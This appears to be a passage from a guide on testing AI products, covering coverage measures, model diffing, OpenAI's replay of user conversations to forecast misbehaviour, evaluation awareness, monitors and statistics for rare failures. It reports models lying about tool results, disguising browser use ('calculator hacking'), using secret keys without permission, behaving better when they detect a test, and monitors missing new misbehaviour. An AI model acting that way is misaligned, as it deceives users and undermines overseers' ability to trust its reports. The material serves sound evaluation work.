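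| Programming tasks | Faulty programs | Found with code coverage | Found with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

Code coverage still found nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so the two work best together. But the comparison probably favours prompt coverage, because GPT-4.1 nano received the prompt with the untested requirements marked, whereas for code coverage it received the faulty program with the untested lines marked. Some of the improvement may come simply from working from the prompt's specification instead of from wrong code. A third group with an unmarked prompt would have shown how much.

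The oracle was also a weak point. On HumanEval+, the new tests made 81 of the 88 faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but only 43 of those 81 were caught by a valid failing test. In the other cases, the test expected the wrong answer or checked too little.

Tambon and colleagues tested only short Python tasks and calculated coverage with two open models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's attention, which companies with closed models don't offer. The researchers accept that attention may not reflect how a model reasons. Nobody has shown that the score works for a long system prompt or an agent's conversations.

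The coding assistant's team can use the idea without the mathematics by numbering the instructions in its system prompt and noting which tests check each one. An instruction with no test is another empty cell. This wouldn't have caught the problem with Claude Code's length limit, because a test of that instruction could have confirmed that the answers were short while the quality of the code fell.

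### Neuron coverage

An older idea was to measure coverage inside the model. A neural network runs the same code for almost every input, so a few tests can bring code coverage close to its maximum. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore measured the share of neurons, the network's small computing units, that the tests covered. A test covered a neuron if it pushed the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. A set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in each of three networks, which seemed to leave room for better tests.

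Critics doubted that a higher neuron coverage score meant more faults found. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which tests generated to raise coverage found fewer defects than a direct search for inputs that cause errors. A later version of the measure tracked how neurons vary together. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), its score depends on the order of the tests and has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

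The evidence for neuron coverage is no better in language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of it on models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than random noise did. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the tests, but a team can measure variety more easily in other ways. A team that uses Claude or GPT through an API also can't see the neurons. Most testing of language models now uses only inputs and outputs, and newer measures of completeness count how many requirements or unsafe patterns the tests cover.

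### A behaviour that no list contains

Suppose the coding assistant's team fills all 26 cells and then adopts a new model that sometimes leaves programs running on the developer's computer after it finishes. Coverage stays at 100%, because neither the number of tested cells nor the total includes that behaviour. OpenAI encountered a real case, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 was a simpler gap, because the behaviour was known but had no release test.

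Few published tests look for such surprises. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test risks defined in advance and 33 search for new examples of risks that people already expect. Five deal with documented problems that safety tests usually ignore, and only two look for entirely unforeseen risks. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out, although doing so takes little work and keeps readers from assuming that a fully filled-in test grid covers every risk.

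Comparing the new model with the old one, known as model diffing, can reveal behaviours that nobody listed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chats. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions into general claims, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this revealed changes that Google hadn't documented, such as a rise in the share of answers containing a table from 0.7% to 13.9%.

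The method failed a harder test, in which the researchers used a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Model diffing showed that the model's answers were shorter and sometimes broke off, but it missed the assumption because few of the prompts would have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues point out that no method limited to outputs can find a difference that never appears in them. A comparison will also miss any fault that both versions share.

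An agent's actions may reveal more than its text. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that summarises each action, groups similar ones and shows a reviewer those that are unusually common in one model's runs. The coding assistant's team could compare the old and new models this way on its 50 tasks. If the new model often used commands that start a program and never stop it, and the old model rarely did, those commands would stand out.

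Researchers with access to the weights can also compare the models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents one such method as a first step that needs rigorous follow-up checks. The checks are needed because these methods can wrongly identify a feature as unique to one model (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Most differences will be harmless, like a preference for tables, so the team has to decide which ones matter. If it decides that leftover programs matter, it adds a row for them to the grid. The row adds four empty cells, so coverage falls from 100% to 87%.

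## Testing on replayed user conversations

Adding a row to the grid for a new kind of misbehavior helps only if some task gives the model a chance to show it. Few people writing tasks would think to check whether a model does arithmetic in its web browser, but among millions of users, somebody will ask a question that triggers this behavior. A company that keeps records of user conversations can replay them with a new model before release and study its answers.

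OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports tests of it on GPT-5 series models.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
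2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

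Suppose a developer asked the coding assistant to tidy up a project folder, and the old model asked for permission before removing anything. In a replay, the new model gets the same request. If it deletes files without asking, the audit in step 3 can catch this even if nobody wrote a test for deleting files.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases.

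### Coverage as a matter of sample size and auditing

Handwritten tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Williams and colleagues argue that replay largely removes this limit, because users' conversations already contain the situations in their natural proportions. The testing team then has to replay enough conversations for a problem to appear, and its audit has to detect it.

More computing power solves the sample-size problem, at least for common failures. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations after release for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, they had a 95% chance of finding every new kind that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies, and they found none.

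The assumption about the audit is harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor that rates misbehaviour by the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. Engineers removed one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions to see how it would rate a kind of misbehaviour its instructions didn't cover. It still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. A serious new problem could therefore be in the sample and never reach a reviewer.

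The best evidence that auditing replayed conversations works comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser for arithmetic and disguises that use. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and such an audit would have found it before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

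Replay also depends on past conversations resembling future ones and on the simulated product behaving like the real one. A bigger sample or a better audit cannot ensure either.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

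Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Counting smaller changes as well, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Replay was still right more often, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

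Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
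| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts in the top three rows are very accurate. In the bottom three, replay predicted a fall, but the rate rose. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast, so a team relying on replay would have thought the problem was nearly gone when it had tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as a factor, max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast), which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The median error across the releases was 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly preserves their order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation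 of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

Replay did no better overall than repeating the old rates. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the planned statistical test was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A team can't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use replay only where it works best. But repeating the old rates can never predict an increase. Replay did predict that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools far more often, which may matter more for a release decision than the average error.

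Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. Afterwards, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates. They also report two errors that they corrected after seeing the results. Both had made replay look better. After the corrections, replay still estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but they do not treat this as confirmation.

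Because the same graders produce both the forecast and the actual rate, comparing the two can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags ten harmless replies in every 100,000, it adds ten to both rates, which may still agree closely. GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, so a few false alarms per 100,000 could account for much of it. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations leads graders to wrongly flag some replies for fabricated facts.

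### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the product. To separate these two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Only the environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | Only the conversations |
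| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both, as in an actual forecast |

Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation, but they can't stop users' behavior from changing from month to month.

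The result may not hold for bigger changes, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and did much the same job, so users had little reason to change what they asked for. Even so, the median category varied more from week to week within a release than between releases. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation, but the variation is still a reason to sample the most recent conversations.

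In the GPT-5.6 system card from July 2026, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models. If the environment distorts both simulations in the same way, the distortion largely cancels out. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

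The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version tested, showed no calculator hacking. Because the earlier simulation was off by a factor of 21, this is reassuring only if the improved one can now reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI also couldn't check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its software too much since then. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old measurement running until it has results to compare them with.

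### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to reason that it is in one. If a model behaves better when it expects to be graded, its test results will make it look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in replay and in six groups of ordinary tests. They used three measures:

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
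|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning says that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in the others |
| It reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often doing schoolwork or trying out the model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) compares models on the same sorting task. It uses fresh test transcripts from each model, so that no model is judging another's habits.

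These figures show that replay is much harder to recognise than benchmarks and staged scenarios. The comparison didn't include OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations, so replay may be no harder to recognise than those. The advantage probably comes from using real conversations, whether or not the sample is representative.

Testers can also use replay to make targeted tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, a method that replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. The coding assistant's team could take a long session in which a developer fixed several bugs and add a final request that tempts the model to delete something. The same paper cites tests of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the environment was made more realistic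 and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, realism may not explain the whole drop, but the result is a reason not to treat rates from staged tests as rates in real use.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a coding agent is harder because one reply can involve hundreds of tool calls. The original files may have changed since, and websites may return different content. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

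OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, this simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call can get an identical result, including any error
- a copy of the project as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need the network
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results
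- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. In later versions, the judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge had also changed, so the decline doesn't prove that the simulations got worse.

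A simulated tool result can be convincing but wrong. The simulator might report that a service accepted a request when the real one would have refused it, so the agent would never face the obstacle that leads it to misbehave. Comparing rates of misbehaviour in replay and real use is therefore a more useful check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, most of the rates were close to those in real use. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its use inside the company showed an increase close to the predicted one.

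OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret key without permission, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so some of the gap between them and Astra may be due to Astra itself rather than to an unrealistic simulation.

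On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it suspected a test, though a model may suspect one without saying so. The close match between replay and real use that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats therefore may not hold for newer agents.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

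Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

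Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its real-world rate. Errors in the WildChat estimates were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

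Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of these models. The researchers leave open whether everyday chats may reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this can't rule out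 a bias towards the company's own models.

WildChat is good enough for an outside group that wants a rough comparison of models in ordinary conversation, but the coding assistant's team would learn little from it about file edits and tool calls.

### What replay leaves out

The main study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded the API, enterprise accounts, the Codex coding agent, temporary chats, employees' own use and conversations with file attachments. A model can behave differently in a chat product and through an API, so the forecasts may not hold for the customers the study left out.

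The candidate model also writes only one reply, in a conversation that an older model shaped, so replay won't show whether the conversation would have gone worse over the next 20 messages. OpenAI found no clear benefit from simulating several turns in early experiments. But those experiments concerned average rates, which may be a poor guide to the unusual conversations in which a model gradually reinforces a delusion.

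New features have no past conversations to replay. If the coding assistant gains the ability to send emails, no old session will contain a request to send one. Staff can supply some conversations by using the feature early. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI drew its internal coding sessions partly from employees' work with a nearly finished version of the new model.

Replays also can't measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests and red teaming for such risks. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, but they haven't tried this.

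A smaller company meets these limits sooner. If the coding assistant's team replayed 20,000 requests and calculator hacking were as common as in GPT-5.4, it would see about seven cases. Unusual configurations could be even rarer. If 1% of requests come from resumed sessions and, independently, 2% go to provider D, only about four of the 20,000 would combine them, too few to reveal most interaction failures. The team could instead replay 1,000 requests in each of the 20 configurations in its pairwise array. This would test real requests in combinations that few customers have tried, but it would no longer estimate how often customers see a failure.

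## How many tests it takes to detect or rule out a rare failure

Suppose the coding assistant's team replays 20,000 requests and the assistant never deletes a file without permission. The failure may still exist but be too rare to have shown up, so the team calculates how high its rate could plausibly be.

### The 3/*n* bound

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

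(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 20,000 clean runs therefore put the limit at 15 failures in 100,000. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, the team needs 300,000 clean runs, or about 474,000 runs in total if one fails.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

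At an assumed 50 cents per run, 300,000 runs cost $150,000. Showing the same limit separately for each of the assistant's 1,080 configurations would take 324 million runs and cost $162 million.

### What pooling assumes

The team could instead spread 300,000 runs evenly over the 1,080 configurations, about 278 in each, and pool the results. If every run succeeds, the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to the average failure rate across the configurations. It applies to each configuration only if they all have the same failure rate, and to customers as a group if the test uses the configurations in the same proportions as customers do.

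An interaction failure violates the assumption that all configurations fail at the same rate. Suppose the assistant deletes files without permission in just one configuration, in 1 of every 200 runs. If the team tests that configuration 278 times, it has a 25% chance of seeing no failure. The pooled claim would still be correct, because the average failure rate over the 1,080 configurations is below 1 in 200,000. But if 30% of real sessions use the broken configuration, customers will see 150 failures per 100,000 sessions.

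As a compromise, the team can assume that every failure depends on at most two settings. It can then do 300,000 clean runs in each of the 20 configurations in its pairwise array, or 6 million in total.

Counting runs from an earlier version is also a form of pooling. Zhao and colleagues give an example with self-driving cars in which strong prior evidence of safety and 69 million miles without a death are enough to accept one version. If the assessor is certain that the next version is no worse, that version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. AI products change often, and a team can rarely be certain that a new model or prompt is no worse, so failure-free runs from an earlier version are much weaker evidence about the new one.

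The 3/*n* bound also holds only if the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause a failure often arrive one after another, and a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state. Both can happen in a coding assistant, where a bad edit stays in the conversation. If the 300,000 runs are really 3,000 sessions of 100 requests each, and the failure affects either a whole session or none of it, the team has only 3,000 independent observations, so the bound is 1 in 1,000.

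Salako and Zhao also show that, with some starting beliefs, a very long series of runs without a failure should eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the software. Such a series can also be a sign that the runs are closely linked, in which case they provide less evidence about future use.

### Detecting a small regression

More often, a team wants to know whether a new version is slightly worse than the old one. Suppose the old version passes 70% of tasks and the new one 67%, a drop about as large as the one Anthropic linked to Claude Code's length limit. The team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (the power). If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is

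*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket adds the variances of the two results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. With 50 tasks per version, the team could reliably detect only drops of about 26 points or more.

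*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula of this kind for language model evaluations. The team can usually use fewer tasks if it tests both versions on the same ones. Tasks with the same result for both versions then cancel out, so only tasks whose result changes add noise. If 12% of tasks go from pass to fail and 9% go from fail to pass, the variance falls from 0.43 to 0.12 + 0.09 − 0.03², or about 0.21, and 1,820 tasks are enough. If only 5% go from pass to fail and 2% go from fail to pass, the team needs about 600.

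Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this saving on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Using the same questions for both models reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.3 to 5.4). The saving is smaller when results vary randomly, because some tasks will give different results even if the product hasn't changed. In Liu and Han's reruns of hard coding tasks, a median of 13% of tasks gave different results. Running each task several times and comparing the averages reduces this noise.

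Kotawala also found that the usual calculators can lead a team to run half the tasks it needs. To tell 65% from 60% when the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.3, a team needs 1,028 shared tasks. With three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala checked, a user who takes the figure for one group and then applies the standard reduction for paired data gets 515.

### Why related tasks count for less

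Running one task five times gives less information than running five different tasks once. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of results per task and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. For the coding assistant's 50 tasks, run five times each with *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 250 runs are equivalent to about 83 independent runs. More repeats of these 50 tasks could never raise that number above 100.

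The loss can be much larger in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment that ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, with design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, the 468 runs gave about as much information as 38 independent ones. Even weak similarity within groups matters when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages affect a language model's judgements, has 8,387 scores for 63 items. With *ρ* at 0.066, those scores give about as much information as 870 independent ones.

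Tasks can also be similar without being repeats, such as when they come from the same project or subject. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with 12,032 questions, was too small to tell apart the models in four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten at the usual 80% power. After allowing for similarity within subjects, it was too small for six of the pairs.

If the team wants to know how the assistant will do on customers' tasks, it should therefore spend its budget on new tasks before adding many repeats. Repeats are more useful for a narrower question, such as whether provider B does worse than provider A on these 50 tasks.

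Testing many configurations further increases the number of tasks needed. If nothing has changed and the team makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of tasks per version from 3,750 to about 7,150. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing evaluations, applies this type of correction to all the comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report. It also calculates sample sizes and allows for repeated runs.

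### How Airbnb handles noisy scores

Airbnb uses language models for features such as customer support and review summaries, and grades many of their outputs with another model. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that the same grader's scores vary by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements are worth 1–3%. Airbnb also uses a language model to write the reference answers, and about three quarters of them change when the model generates them again. A 2% rise in the score could therefore come from a better product, variation in the grader's scores or new reference answers.

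Airbnb found that grading the same output several times is a good way to find unstable cases. For example, one output's five scores might fall between 0.78 and 0.81, while another output's five scores range from 0.45 to 0.88. But doing this for every example, system and grader cost too much. More than half the outputs were identical across the candidate versions, so Airbnb stored and reused the references and scores. Two versions that give the same answer to a question now get the same score, so any difference between their totals comes from the answers that changed.

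Reusing a stored score makes comparisons cheaper and removes noise the tests themselves created, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. If the grader gives an answer an unusually low score the first time, that score stays too low in every later comparison. Airbnb partly addresses this by checking whether a result holds with a different grader. Saberidokht argues against acting on a statistically significant difference that reverses with another grader.

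The coding assistant's team would benefit less from stored scores, because two long agent sessions are rarely identical. The team could still reuse its reference answers and the scores for short outputs such as tool calls.

### When most flags are false

A grader that is accurate enough for common problems can produce mostly false flags when the problem is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 outputs are bad. The grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outputs, which is about 100. About 91% of its 110 flags are therefore false.

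The flag rate is also 11 times the true failure rate, which makes changes in the failure rate hard to see. If a new version doubled the bad outputs from 10 to 20, the flags would rise from about 110 to 120. Two samples of this size typically differ by about 15 flags through chance alone, so nobody would notice the increase.

People can review the flagged outputs, though here they would read 110 to find 10. In a test of 300,000 runs, they would have about 300 to read even if the assistant never failed. That is manageable for short outputs but slow for long coding sessions. Reviewers also won't see failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the team needs 600,000 runs without a confirmed failure to support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

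The team also needs 3,000 good outputs without a false flag to show, by the 3/*n* bound, that the grader's false-flag rate is below 0.1%. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes Airbnb's practice of checking a grader against 50 to 100 labelled examples and aiming for agreement in the high 80s or 90s per cent. That is reasonable for a problem like wordiness, which affects 8 of 100 answers in the paper's worked example. But 100 good outputs without a false flag show only that the false-flag rate is below 3%, so the grader could still produce nearly 3,000 false flags per 100,000 outputs.

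A summary score for the grader can hide this problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of classifiers, can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. They also found that even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims when the records count errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. The team should therefore report the grader's false flags and missed failures separately.

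### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can use an adversarial search to look for inputs that cause a failure. A program repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to the unwanted behaviour. A few hundred attempts can find a failure that a million random tests would miss.

But an adversarial search doesn't measure how often customers will see the failure. It may find prompts so strange that no customer would ever write them, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It may also search the wrong kind of input or get stuck, so finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply, because the prompts aren't a random sample of real use.

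Importance sampling does give a rate. The team deliberately tests more of the risky requests, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of the weights of the failed runs

A run's weight is how common its type of request is in real use divided by how common it is in the test. Suppose 1 in 1,000 customer requests is to delete something. The team tests only deletion requests, and 10 out of 1,000 fail. Each run has a weight of 1/1,000, so the overall rate of these failures is 10/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. A random sample would need about a million requests to contain 10 of them. If none of the deletion requests fail, 300 runs are enough to put the limit at 1 in 100,000, while a random sample would need 300,000.

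This works only if the team knows how common deletion requests are and the failure doesn't occur on other requests. If the assistant also deletes files while cleaning up after a bug fix, the test can't detect it, and the calculated limit is wrong. Including some ordinary requests gives the team a chance to notice such failures. Airbnb's end-to-end test set similarly combines typical traffic with extra cases from rare languages and past incidents. Its raw failure rate would need to be weighted before it could be used to predict how often customers will see failures.

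### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Direct measurement can detect failure rates only down to a limit, which is about one in 200,000 messages for OpenAI's replayed conversations. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method uses the fact that a query may get a safe answer once but an unsafe one if sent often enough. They call the chance of an unsafe answer the query's elicitation probability.

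The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an especially risky query. Jones and colleagues found that the rise often follows a regular pattern. They convert each probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger *n*. In effect, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. An invented example with a factor of two thirds looks like this:

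| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a company deciding whether to release a model. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

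Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

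The forecasts depend on real queries having the same distribution as the test queries. That would no longer hold if attackers adapted to the model or customers started using the product in a new way. Each forecast is also based on only ten queries, so a different sample can change it substantially. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and real use can involve many more.

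The method works less well for interaction failures, which need an exact combination of settings. If a bug appears only after a session has been idle for an hour, and the test contains no such sessions, every measured probability may be close to zero, and the line through them can't predict a sudden jump. The method is better suited to failures, such as harmful answers, that become gradually more likely as requests get riskier.

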